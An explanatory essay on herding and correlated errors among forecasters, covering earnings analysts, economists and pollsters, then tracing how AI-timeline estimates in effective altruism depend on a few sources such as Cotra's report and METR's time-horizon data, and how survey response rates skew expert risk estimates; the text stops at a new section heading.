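Suppose eleven analysts use separate information to forecast a company's earnings per share, and none tends to be too high or too low. If they typically miss the outcome by $1, they should miss in different directions, so their forecasts should differ from one another by about as much as they err. But if all eleven forecasts lie within 10 cents of their average and the outcome is $1 away from it, their errors can't be independent. Gualdi and De Martino (2009), in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, give the same benchmark, that the ratio of error to disagreement should be close to 1 for independent forecasters.

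In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud calculated this ratio for forecasts made between 1987 and 2004. About 11 analysts followed the average US company in their data.

| Companies | Number | Error divided by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 445 | about 7 |
| US, in the S&P index | 491 | about 10 |
| Japan | 402 | about 20 |
| United Kingdom | 302 | about 20 |
| US, all | 1,663 | about 40 |

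The highest ratios are doubtful, because elsewhere the paper puts the error at only 3 to 10 times the disagreement. Guedj and Bouchaud also squared the errors before averaging them, which lets a few very large errors dominate, while apparently taking a plain average of the disagreements. But they measured the error of the analysts' average forecast, which should be only about 0.3 times the disagreement for eleven independent analysts, so even a ratio of 7 understates how far the analysts were from independence.

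Guedj and Bouchaud conclude that only copying can explain such ratios. They argue that if the analysts had shared good information, their forecasts would have been accurate. But their year-ahead forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that last year's earnings would repeat. The information must therefore have been ambiguous, and people who interpret ambiguous information separately should disagree.

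### Surprises that affect everyone

This argument does not account for events that nobody had information about. Suppose the eleven analysts study the company separately and all expect it to earn $5 a share, give or take 10 cents. A fire then closes its main factory, and it earns $4. The typical error is about $1 and the ratio about 10, even though no analyst copied another. A recession or a jump in the oil price could have the same effect on hundreds of companies at once.

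Guedj and Bouchaud's own data show signs of such shared surprises. Across 324 large US companies between 1990 and 2003, big forecast errors tended to occur together in certain industries, including finance and communications. Events that hit a whole industry, or assumptions that its analysts share, are a more natural explanation than copying, because copying among the analysts who follow one bank doesn't explain why forecasts for other banks were wrong at the same time.

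Economists' errors overlap heavily even when they can't see one another's current forecasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters collects all answers before publishing any. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, used the survey to study 15,455 contests. In each contest, a group of economists, about 35 on average, forecast one indicator for one quarter. A randomly chosen economist had an expected error of about 22%, only slightly more than the error of about 20% for the group's average forecast.

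If the economists' errors had been independent and centred on the truth, averaging 35 forecasts would have cut the error to about a sixth, or less than 4%. The error hardly fell, so most of it must have been shared. Some of the shared error could come from copying, since respondents can look up the previous quarter's median. But they also rely on the same official statistics, and a recession surprises most of them at once. The percentages are rough because a few very large misses pull them up. The group's average forecast was within 5% of the outcome in 58% of the contests.

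Disagreement is still a partial guide to how difficult a forecast is. For large US companies, Guedj and Bouchaud found a correlation of 0.46 between the analysts' disagreement and the error of their average forecast. But the fitted line predicts a sizeable error even when the analysts agree perfectly.

### Revising toward the last consensus

Researchers can also look for herding by following the same forecasters over time. Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002), in *Copycats and Common Swings*, used a monthly survey that publishes the average forecast of GDP growth. A firm could forecast growth in a given year up to 24 times, starting in January of the year before. For growth in 1993 to 1996, they estimated the equation

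new forecast = constant + a × own last forecast + b × last month's average + c × last month's spread

A positive b means that a firm's new forecast tends to be higher when last month's average was higher, even if its own last forecast was the same. Among 31 firms forecasting growth in the United Kingdom, b was significantly positive for 19, and the median b across all 31 was 0.27. Three firms gave last month's average more weight than their own last forecast. Foreign-owned firms followed the average less than British ones did.

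By contrast, the 17 firms forecasting US growth stayed close to their own previous forecasts. The coefficient was 0.85 on a firm's own last forecast and 0.04 on last month's average, so raising that average by one percentage point would have raised the firms' next forecasts by only 0.04 points. Gallo and colleagues describe imitation in the United States as quite strong, but a coefficient of 0.04 suggests that it was slight.

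In December 1995, US forecasters' estimates of growth for that year ranged from 2.6% to 3.4%, but the preliminary official figure was 2.1%. Gallo and colleagues consider such misses unsurprising given the imitation they found. However, they measured very little imitation in the US, so an event that none of the forecasters foresaw is at least as good an explanation. Either way, they are right that the spread of forecasts should not be used as the margin of error for the average.

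Fuhrer (2015), in *Expectations as a Source of Macroeconomic Persistence*, found a much stronger pull toward the median in the Philadelphia survey. He measured how each economist's inflation forecast for a given quarter changed from one survey to the next. An economist whose forecast had been one point above the median lowered it by 0.58 points on average. For unemployment, the figure was 0.67 points.

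These economists might all have been reacting to the same news. To allow for this, Fuhrer added the change in the median forecast to his inflation equation, and the coefficient on the gap from the median stayed at about 0.6. He also checked whether economists were following prominent colleagues instead of the median. The coefficient was only 0.11 for the gap from the three economists with the best recent records, and 0.33 for the gap from the longest-serving participants. When he put all three gaps into the same equation, the median kept its influence and the others had little or none.

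### Movement toward the median without herding

Forecasters can move toward the median forecast without knowing what it is. Clements (2018), in *Do macroforecasters herd?*, shows that the usual tests for herding give false positives when forecasters differ because of noise rather than private information, or when they are slow to absorb news.

Suppose every economist thinks inflation will be 2%, but each makes a new random error every quarter, perhaps by rounding or by judging in a hurry. Someone who says 3% in spring will on average say 2% in summer, because her spring error is unlikely to recur. Her forecast therefore moves, on average, all the way to the median, even if she never looked at the median.

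Slow updating has a similar effect. If news lowers the sensible forecast from 3% to 2% and 60 of 100 economists respond immediately, the median drops to 2%. When the other 40 catch up the next quarter, they move from 3% to the previous quarter's median, but they are responding to the news, not to their colleagues.

Fuhrer anticipated part of this objection. He reports a simulation in which economists knew the correct model and added random noise, and they showed no tendency to move toward the median. This result is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, since errors that are new each quarter should produce that tendency.

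Fuhrer's results for households also suggest that noise matters. The University of Michigan interviews some households twice, six months apart. By the second interview, these households had closed about 70% of the gap between their first inflation forecast and the median, slightly more than the professionals did. Fuhrer suggests that they may check the news before the second interview. But few households are likely to know the median forecast, and an unusually high or low first answer would tend to be followed by a more ordinary one anyway.

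Clements tested US quarterly forecasts of inflation and output growth from 1981 to 2013 and found no support for herding. Fuhrer's later paper, *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, shifts the emphasis to under-reaction to new information, which it describes as the most robust pattern. It suggests that forecasts may be anchored to a variable's long-run average or some other salient number.

### Analysts who exaggerate their differences

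Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test that can tell copying from a shared surprise. It builds on the idea that an honest median forecast should be too high half the time, whatever the consensus was. The test averages two shares:

S = ½ × (share of above-consensus forecasts that prove too high + share of below-consensus forecasts that prove too low)

S should be about 0.5 for honest forecasters, lower for those who herd and higher for those who exaggerate. For example, an analyst's research might point to $2.20 when the consensus is $2.00. If she announces $2.30 to stand out, the outcome will usually be lower than her forecast.

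A shared surprise has much less effect on S. In a recession, perhaps 90% of the above-consensus forecasts prove too high, but only 10% of the below-consensus forecasts prove too low. The average of the two shares is still 50%.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that stock analysts did the opposite of herding. They overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information, and did so more when they had less information. This is compatible with the large ratios of error to disagreement in Guedj and Bouchaud's data. For example, two analysts whose research suggests earnings of $4.95 and $5.05 per share might forecast $4.90 and $5.10 to stand out. This would double their disagreement, but it would still be much smaller than their error if the company earned $4.

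Several studies of economists have reached similar conclusions. Pierdzioch and colleagues found that forecasters exaggerated their differences when predicting housing starts, and Broughton and Lobo, in *Herding and Anchoring in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found the same for forecasts of an index of US manufacturing. Clements (2015), in *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?*, applied Bernhardt and colleagues' test to forecasts of annual growth and inflation. Forecasters tended to exaggerate their differences, except at the shortest horizon, where they tended to herd.

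Other studies of stock analysts, however, found evidence of herding. Huang and colleagues, in *Who Herds? Who Doesn't?*, estimated that more than 60% of analysts herd toward the consensus. *Do financial analysts herd* uses a prediction from game theory that, as more analysts join, forecasts should move closer together if analysts want to match one another and spread apart if they want to stand out. It reports strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to match.

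The findings may conflict partly because analysts really do differ. Gualdi and De Martino cite an estimate that about 75% of analysts herd and about 10% do the opposite. A single average for the whole profession would hide this difference, and could even show exaggeration if the minority exaggerated enough.

### How reputation can reward either behaviour

Economists have long suspected that concern for reputation makes people herd. In Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), investment managers imitate one another because clients expect able managers to reach the same conclusion. If an investment fails, managers who agreed can share the blame.

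A simplified example shows how strong the incentive to herd can be. Clients think each of two managers has a 50% chance of being able. Able managers always see the same evidence, which is sometimes misleading, while the other managers' evidence is no better than a coin toss. Two able managers therefore always agree, while any other pair agrees half the time. If the second manager agrees with the first, clients should conclude that there is a 60% chance she is able. If she disagrees, they should lower that chance to 33%. If she cares only about how able clients think she is, she will agree with her colleague whatever her own evidence suggests.

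Ottaviani and Sørensen's models, described earlier using the economist who announces 2.5%, predict that forecasters will herd or exaggerate depending on what clients reward, so whether a profession herds should depend on how its members earn their living. A stock analyst who hopes to become famous for one bold forecast that proves correct has different incentives from one who mainly fears dismissal.

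Forecasters can herd even when they aren't concerned about their reputations. Gualdi and De Martino simulated 1,000 forecasters who earned points only for accuracy. Each learned from experience whether to rely on private information or on the average of like-minded peers. When the forecasters' abilities differed most, the ratio of error to disagreement rose to about 5. A firm might also herd for convenience, submitting something close to the last consensus when it has done no new work but must forecast every month to stay in a survey.

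### Polls that agree too closely

Election polls should disagree by a predictable amount even if every pollster does a perfect job, because each poll questions a different random sample of voters. If a share p of voters supports a candidate, the typical sampling error in a poll of n people is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

When support is at 50%, a poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from random sampling. If ten such polls varied only because of random sampling, their results would have a standard deviation as small as about 0.6 points only about once in 600 sets of ten.

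Pollsters can herd without inventing any answers. They might decide not to publish a surprising result. They also have to adjust their samples and estimate who will vote, and there are several defensible ways to do both. A pollster who tries several and publishes the result closest to other polls has herded, perhaps without meaning to.

To detect this across many polls, a statistician can divide each result into parts:

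poll result = true support + error shared by all polls + pollster's usual lean + sampling error

The model then multiplies the theoretical variance of the sampling error by a factor k, which it estimates from the data. A k of 1 means that polls vary as much as their sample sizes imply, and a k well below 1 means that they agree too closely. In the example, k is about 0.14, because the observed variance is 0.36 and the theoretical variance is 2.5. Many models of polls can't reveal herding because they can only add variance to the sampling error.

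With this test, unlike the comparison of error with disagreement, a shared error can't be mistaken for herding. If every pollster fails to reach the same kind of voter, all the polls shift in the same direction and the gaps between them stay the same.

But honest adjustments can also reduce the spread. Many pollsters weight their samples so that the share of people who backed each party last time matches the actual result. Suppose voters split evenly between two parties last time and 95% of each party's voters will stay loyal. Weighting then reduces the typical sampling error from 1.6 points to about 0.7, so ten polls that differ by 0.6 points would no longer be suspicious. A fair test has to use the spread expected after weighting. It also helps to check whether polls by the same firms move closer together as the election approaches, when pollsters may worry more about being the only one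 who gets it wrong.

### Forecasts that cannot yet be scored

Most of these tests don't work for forecasts of AI catastrophe this century. Both the ratio of error to disagreement and Bernhardt and colleagues' test require known outcomes. The polling test does not, but it depends on knowing how much honest polls should differ. Nobody knows how much honest forecasts of AI timelines should differ, so a narrow range of dates isn't by itself evidence of herding.

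Researchers could already study revisions, since the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeats some of its questions, but they would first have to rule out noise. A panelist with no firm view may answer 30% one year and 10% the next, and the change could bring her closer to a median she has never seen. Randomly choosing which panelists see the median would avoid this problem, because noise affects both groups alike. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* used random assignment to vary the information available to earnings forecasters.

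Reputation could matter more when there is no outcome to judge a forecast by. In the example of the two managers, clients judged the second manager's ability before they learned how the investment had turned out. A forecaster writing about 2100 may only ever be judged this way, so she has a stronger reason to agree with people her audience already respects. She may also still have an incentive to exaggerate, because a startling forecast attracts attention before anyone knows whether it is right.

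The economists' shared errors are a more direct warning for AI forecasters. Economists forecast quantities with decades of past data, get feedback every quarter and can't see one another's current answers. Even so, averaging their forecasts barely reduces the error. AI forecasters have less feedback and often start from the same published estimates and the same trends in computing. If twenty of them worked separately and all gave dates between 2035 and 2040, the true date could still easily fall outside that range.

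## Who defers to whom on AI timelines in effective altruism

In October 2022, Clarke surveyed users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related site for writing about reasoning and AI, about whose views on AI timelines they deferred to. The survey was attached to *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post suggesting that most people's timelines came from the same ten or so individuals. The 91 respondents could each give a first, second and third choice.

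### The 2022 survey

Clarke and McCaffary's *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports that the two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents themselves. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Four people followed:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
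- Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy

Respondents named each of these four at least about twice as often as anyone outside the group, so they must have named Cotra at least about four times as often as any of those others. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

Because some of these people held related views, Clarke and McCaffary also counted Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report as one source, and Yudkowsky and MIRI as another. That reduces the top five individuals to three sources. Cotra's report had relied partly on Christiano's judgement of how fast algorithms improve, and Karnofsky's forecast had relied partly on Cotra's report, so a respondent who named all three people had not consulted three independent sources.

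Clarke and McCaffary counted Kokotajlo separately from Cotra, but they could have grouped the two, since he had reached his median of about 2030 by changing the inputs in her spreadsheet. A mistake in the structure of her model could have affected both forecasts, even though they were 20 years apart.

Clarke still found more variety than expected, with more people claiming a view of their own and fewer relying on Metaculus or on surveys of AI researchers. The ranking may also be specific to these two forums. A commenter pointed out that the research organization Epoch had given less weight to Cotra and more to Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety.

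The answer "myself" is the hardest to trust, because people in this community admire those who have worked out their own view. One commenter thought anonymity would not remove the pressure to claim one, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view. Another, who had taken the survey, could not remember claiming an independent view but thought they probably had. Looking back, this person thought the "view" had been mostly confusion, disagreement with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from friends. Cotra's estimate of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years had influenced it heavily.

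The survey was also open to anyone, and the 91 people who responded may not be typical even of forum users. It did not ask respondents why they deferred to someone or how much weight they gave each person. "Deferring" was ambiguous too. Suppose two people expected transformative AI in 2070 and then read Cotra's report. One might adopt her estimate of 2050 and the other might move only to 2060, but both could say they deferred to her. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to those named more often, in which case respondents depended on even fewer people than the results suggest.

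These answers also date from a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey since. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting of leaders in existential risk gave a median date of 2033 for AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs, but the organizers did not ask whose forecasts the attendees relied on.

### How Cotra's 2050 spread

In her report, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed to train a transformative AI system every two to three and a half years, while cheaper chips and larger budgets would increase how much a developer could afford. With the knowledge available in 2020, training might take about 10²⁸ operations if it resembled the learning in one human lifetime, or about 10⁴¹ if it had to match all of evolution. She assigned probabilities to these and several intermediate possibilities. Her spreadsheet gave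 a median year of 2053, which she rounded to 2050.

She treated that year as a rough estimate and thought someone could plausibly defend a median as early as 2040 or as late as 2090. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she added that her model mostly estimated when the computation would be affordable, and that a shortage of data or suitable training environments could cause delays.

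Karnofsky summarized the evidence on timelines in a 2021 blog post, which gave his reading of Cotra's results and his own forecast.

| Forecast of transformative AI | By 2036 | Even chance by | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report | 18% | 2050 | 80% |
| Karnofsky's summary of her report | more than 10% | about 2055 | about 80% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | more than 10% | about 2060 | about two thirds |

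Karnofsky's forecast also drew on a survey of AI researchers, whose median was about 2060, and on a much more sceptical Open Philanthropy report that gave a 20% chance by 2100. Six of the nine pieces of evidence in his summary came from Open Philanthropy, as he acknowledged. Volunteers who reviewed the post found his forecast consistent with its sources but asked him to state how much weight he had given each one. Without those weights, readers of Cotra's report can't tell how much his 2060 estimate adds to it.

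Kokotajlo instead went through her report's spreadsheet and replaced its inputs with ones he thought more accurate, including a lower requirement for computation. As a simplified example, suppose the affordable amount of computation doubles every two years relative to the required amount. Someone who thinks the requirement is 1,000 times lower, which is about ten halvings, will then get a date about 20 years earlier, such as 2030 instead of 2050.

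Yudkowsky argued that the model's ability to support either date was a reason to distrust it, since people probably start with an intuition and look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found cause and effect hard to separate. He agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. If Yudkowsky is right, the model is less useful, but Kokotajlo's date is also more independent of Cotra's than it seems.

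In other cases it is harder to tell whether a forecaster deferred. One forum user, whose timelines had shortened after AI did unexpectedly well on a set of mathematics problems, reported about a 20% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, almost exactly Cotra's original figures. The user had thought about the subject at length and named Cotra and Karnofsky as reference points, so the match could reflect deference, separate reasoning or both.

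In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky claimed that Open Philanthropy's position in 2020 seemed to centre on Cotra's median estimate of 2050, and that mistaken beliefs about timelines and risk had controlled its funding. Several people familiar with the foundation disagreed. One replied that many staff had medians of less than 30 years, and that most of the AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk. Another recalled a private event in 2018 at which advisers to the foundation took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential.

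These are recollections from years later, when short timelines had become much more respectable. But if they are accurate, people who took 2050 to be Open Philanthropy's view were deferring to an estimate that many of its staff did not share. Publication could also lag well behind private opinion. A contributor to a later Open Philanthropy report on how fast AI might advance said that its basic model existed by December 2021, about a year before it became public.

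### What happened when the forecasters changed their minds

In August 2022, two months before Clarke's survey, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. A respondent who deferred to her in October might therefore have meant either date, depending on whether they had seen the update. Readers who took their date from Karnofsky's summary were even less likely to notice that one of its main sources had changed.

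In *AI Timelines*, a discussion published in 2023, Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 13 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs people then did remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a median of four years, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch, gave 40. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question.

Her timelines had become much shorter again by around the start of 2025. She had expected AI agents to take two or three years to master a set of tests she had helped fund, but they seemed likely to take half that time. She also said she now deferred heavily to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and to engineers there and at METR. She thought they understood the theoretical arguments as well as she did and had far more practical experience with the latest systems. She hardly used AI in her own work and was unsure whether this should make her more sceptical, but she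 mostly deferred to the people around her, who thought it unimportant.

Cotra was open about all this and had good reasons for it. But anyone still deferring to her in 2025 was also partly deferring to Greenblatt and the engineers. If they also took account of Redwood's forecasts, they would be counting Greenblatt's judgement twice.

Influence can also run in the other direction. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of powerful AI by that date at around 6% and thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, among others, for comments or discussion. The acknowledgement doesn't show that anyone changed an estimate to match someone else's, but it does mean that readers can't assume these forecasters reached their views independently.

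*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years, kept its date after the forecast behind it changed. According to one of its authors, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they started writing and had moved to 2028 before publication, but changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The scenario was also meant to represent his view, not an average of the authors' views, and Lifland's median was reportedly 2031. The co-authors considered 2027 plausible, but none of them had it as their median at publication, so a reader would be wrong to count them as separate forecasts of 2027.

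### One dataset behind three estimates

Forecasters now rely less on Cotra's biological comparisons and more on measurements of what AI can do. The best-known measurements come from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests AI systems on the same tasks. A system's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Cotra, the host, Wiblin, described METR's research on autonomous abilities as extremely influential and widely read in policy circles. According to Wiblin, Cotra has since joined METR's technical staff.

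In the spring of 2026, three organizations published similar estimates of how long these horizons were taking to double. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 4.2 months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project, gave 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave roughly four months. A government body, a forecasting group and an AI developer would seem to be very different sources.

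However, they were looking largely at the same measurements. The institute's figure of 4.2 months is for METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a system completes four times out of five. METR calculates this from the same tests as the 50% horizon, so the two are not separate evidence. AI Futures says its forecasts extend METR's trend and then adjust it, for example to allow for the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic's figure also appears to describe METR's series, which includes results for Anthropic's own models.

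An error in METR's data would therefore affect all three estimates. Suppose METR puts one model's horizon at 1 hour and puts the horizon of a model released nine months later at 5 hours. That implies a doubling time of 3.9 months. If METR then finds that the second figure should have been 4 hours, the doubling time becomes 4.5 months, and everyone who used the data has to make the same correction. A 20% reduction like this is realistic, since in March 2026 METR fixed a modelling problem that lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

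Errors that affect all systems equally would matter less. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the possibility that evaluations like METR's get less out of AI systems than they could with better supporting software. If this halved every system's measured horizon, the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the proportional shortfall changed from one generation of models to the next. But small errors in the doubling time have large effects on a forecast. Over two years, horizons that double every four months grow 64-fold, while horizons that double every six months grow 16-fold.

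METR has also said that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best systems had reached by the spring of 2026. So all three organizations were extending a trend whose most recent points were the least certain.

Analysts can use METR's measurements without deferring to a conclusion, since they can still disagree about whether the trend will continue and whether success on software tasks means much for other work. The UK institute provides some separate evidence from its own cybersecurity tasks, on which AI has also been improving quickly, though these cover a narrower kind of work. According to one of its authors, *AI 2027* was almost finished before METR published its first report on time horizons, so the scenario's date did not originally come from METR's trend. Its authors' later forecasts are less independent of that trend.

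Expert surveys also ask about the same data. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast progress on METR's benchmark. A question like that draws every panelist's attention to METR's results around the time they answer questions about AGI.

### The argument over deferring

Lewis's defence of modesty, described earlier, recommends that people give their own impression no more weight than they would if it were somebody else's. By this standard, most people should defer to others on timelines. Someone who has spent a weekend on the question should hardly adjust Cotra's median.

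Deferring to forecasters is difficult because they disagree. In the 2023 discussion, the three forecasters' medians were 4, 13 and 40 years, a tenfold range. A reader who deferred to all three equally and took the middle answer would say 13 years, as would a reader who simply copied Cotra. Their answers alone would not show that the first reader had considered two forecasters whom the second had ignored.

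People who want to choose between experts can look at their track records. Wiblin mentions that Cotra recently came third out of 413 participants in a contest to forecast AI developments. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that dramatic and confident beliefs about technology have guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage, and that people should remember how the older ones turned out before deferring to him about AI risk. A track record seems a better basis for trust than the one a commenter under Clarke's post admitted to, which was noticing how much smarter Yudkowsky was. But a contest lasting a year or so tests only part of what a long-range forecast requires, and in the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions did not predict people's beliefs about existential risk.

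One reason to form one's own view is to know what would change it. Another commenter under Clarke's post described a person who drops their own model of AI progress and adopts the estimate of someone they consider smarter. The new estimate may be a little more accurate, but the person no longer knows when to revise it. If the price of computing suddenly fell, for example, someone who had only memorized "2050" would have to wait for Cotra to publish a new date instead of working one out with Cotra's model.

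Deferring to a better-informed person can be sensible for each member of a group and still deprive the group of information. Suppose the best informed of ten researchers forecasts 2040. The other nine know less overall, but each has noticed something she has missed, such as a shortage of electrical equipment or an unpublished result in robotics. If they all adopt her forecast, each will probably be more accurate than before, but a newcomer who asks all ten won't hear about anything the other nine noticed.

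Supporters of deference can answer that the nine could have adopted 2040 for their own plans and still mentioned what they had noticed. This is roughly Lewis's position, since he wants people to keep the two numbers apart. The commenter who described the borrowed estimate doubted that people can do this for long. For example, the respondent to Clarke's survey who thought they had an independent view later found that it contained Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

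So the dispute is partly about whether people can keep an independent impression while acting on a more modest view. If they can, deferring does the group very little harm. Otherwise, a community needs some members who give their own reasoning more weight than their individual accuracy would justify. The survey's large number of "myself" answers would then be a good sign, provided those respondents really had worked through the question on their own.

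### Deference cascades and what to say in public

A commenter on Clarke's post tried to trace a belief to its source. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would very soon reach some milestone. When asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter found a couple of those trusted people, who said they had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The milestone arrived about a year later, so those who deferred were right. But their opinions provided little more evidence than Hassabis's alone, and they would all have been wrong if he had been.

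Stories like this are hard to check, and the commenter no longer remembered what the milestone was. But they show why accuracy can't reveal a cascade. A chain of people repeating a good forecaster looks like a well-informed crowd until the forecaster makes a mistake.

Some forecasters try to prevent cascades by publishing numbers that reflect their own view more than other people's. One of them gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, in reply to an essay in which Toby Ord recommended keeping a wide range of timelines in mind. The forecaster explained in a footnote that these figures were somewhat closer to their own view than to the view they held after deferring. Taking other experts into account would widen the range and make the median later, but it would also raise the chance of very early dates.

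A forecast "somewhat closer" to the forecaster's independent view helps readers who want to combine several forecasts, because it depends less on the others. It is less helpful to someone who needs a single best guess to plan around, such as an official deciding when a regulator must be ready. That reader needs the forecaster's all-things-considered view and will get a median that is somewhat too early. Neither reader can tell from "somewhat closer" how much the forecaster still deferred to others. The forecaster admitted that the two views were hard to separate because both were formed by talking to many other people.

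Forecasters could help readers by publishing both their own estimate and the one they reach after deferring to others. A forecaster could say, for example, "My own model gives 2031. I plan around 2034, mainly because Cotra and Erdil expect it later." Anyone collecting independent estimates could use 2031, and anyone who later heard that Cotra had changed her mind would know that 2034 was out of date.

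## How recruitment and response rates produce agreement

Forecasters who don't defer to anyone can still appear to agree if a survey collects answers mainly from people with one opinion. Suppose 1,000 specialists study some danger, and 200 of them think the risk is high. A researcher emails all 1,000. Half of the worried specialists reply, because they care about the subject, but only 5% of the other 800 do. That makes 100 replies from the first group and 40 from the second, so 71% of the respondents think the risk is high, although only 20% of all the specialists do.

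The general rule is simplest in odds:

odds of "high" among replies = odds of "high" among all specialists × (response rate of the worried / response rate of the others)

In the example, there is one worried specialist for every four who are not worried. The worried are ten times as likely to reply, so the replies include ten from worried specialists for every four from the others, which makes 71% of the replies worried.

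The overall response rate was 14%. A low rate doesn't make a survey wrong by itself, and this one would have been about right if 14% of each group had replied. But a higher rate limits how wrong the result can be. If 900 of the 1,000 specialists had replied, at most about 22% of them could have said "high", because only 200 specialists were worried.

### Who answers surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has a response rate close to the one in the example. For the 2023 edition, AI Impacts emailed 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. It received 2,778 replies, or 15% of the working addresses, so the views of the other 85% of recipients are unknown.

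Survey results could be skewed if researchers with one view are more likely to reply than others. In the latest edition, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. If researchers with this view were twice as likely to reply as others, the share among everyone invited would be about 34%. If they were half as likely to reply, it would be about 68%.

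The bias could go in either direction. Researchers who worry about AI have more reason to fill in a long questionnaire about its dangers. But everyone on the mailing list has chosen to work on AI, and someone who came to think the work was dangerous might have left the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such optimism could make the forecast dates too early and the risk estimates too low.

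Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) because some circles took the risks of advanced AI seriously while others ignored them or considered them science fiction. People who consider a subject science fiction have little reason to answer a survey about it. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and the 2047 estimate from AI Impacts' 2023 survey falls within that range. The two surveys may agree because expert opinion is stable, or because the same kind of researcher answered both.

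AI Impacts has tried to reduce the problem by paying respondents, who in 2023 could choose a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. Payment gives people who find the subject dull a reason to reply. The researchers also checked for participation bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but they could compare only known characteristics of people who had not replied, which did not include their opinions about AI risk.

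Payments could also provide a better check on whether reluctant researchers think much like willing ones. AI Impacts has tried different amounts over the years to get more replies. If it offered a randomly chosen half of the researchers much more money, and their response rate rose from 15% to 30%, it could compare the two halves' answers. Similar answers would suggest that the two groups think alike.

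### The XPT's experts

The XPT's organizers looked for experts at organizations working on existential risk, in university departments and in company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum could express interest through the call *participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, which linked to a form with questions about their views on existential risk. Hundreds of people responded, and the organizers offered places to those with the most expertise.

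The final group of 80 experts consisted of 32 specialists in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate. This total matches one summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which gives 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, so another of its posts probably reversed the two figures by mistake.

According to the institute's report, the experts were much more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42% compared with 9%) and to have spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk (44% compared with 11%).

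Without effective altruists, the AI experts' median of 3% could have been as low as about 0.8%, which is still twice the superforecasters' 0.38%. This rough calculation assumes that 12 of the 29 experts, or about 42%, had attended a meetup and gave the 12 highest answers. The median of the rest would be the ninth-lowest answer, which is about 0.8% because the 29 answers lay fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1% and near certainty.

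Even this extreme assumption doesn't close the gap. But the 42% covers experts in every field, and the share could have been higher among AI specialists. If it was 60%, removing the highest 60% of answers would lower the median to about 0.4% and almost close the gap. The institute could replace this guesswork by publishing the AI experts' forecasts separately for people who had and had not attended a meetup. That would still be a crude test, since someone can attend one meetup out of curiosity, or worry about AI without ever attending.

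A commenter on the tournament's results suggested that it may also have selected for experts who are more open to unorthodox ideas in general, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. Superforecasters already make forecasts as a hobby or a job, but it is unusual for an expert to spend months on a forecasting tournament. The commenter took the experts' high dropout rate as a sign that many had doubts about taking part.

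This could well have affected who signed up, but it is a less convincing explanation of who stayed. If the least worried AI experts had been the most likely to leave, the group's median should have risen during the tournament, other things being equal. Instead, it fell from 6% to 3%.

The concerned group's high median in the 2023 adversarial collaboration is even weaker evidence of how many AI experts are worried, because Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism had referred the group's members to the Forecasting Research Institute.

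### A survey of people who work on AI risk

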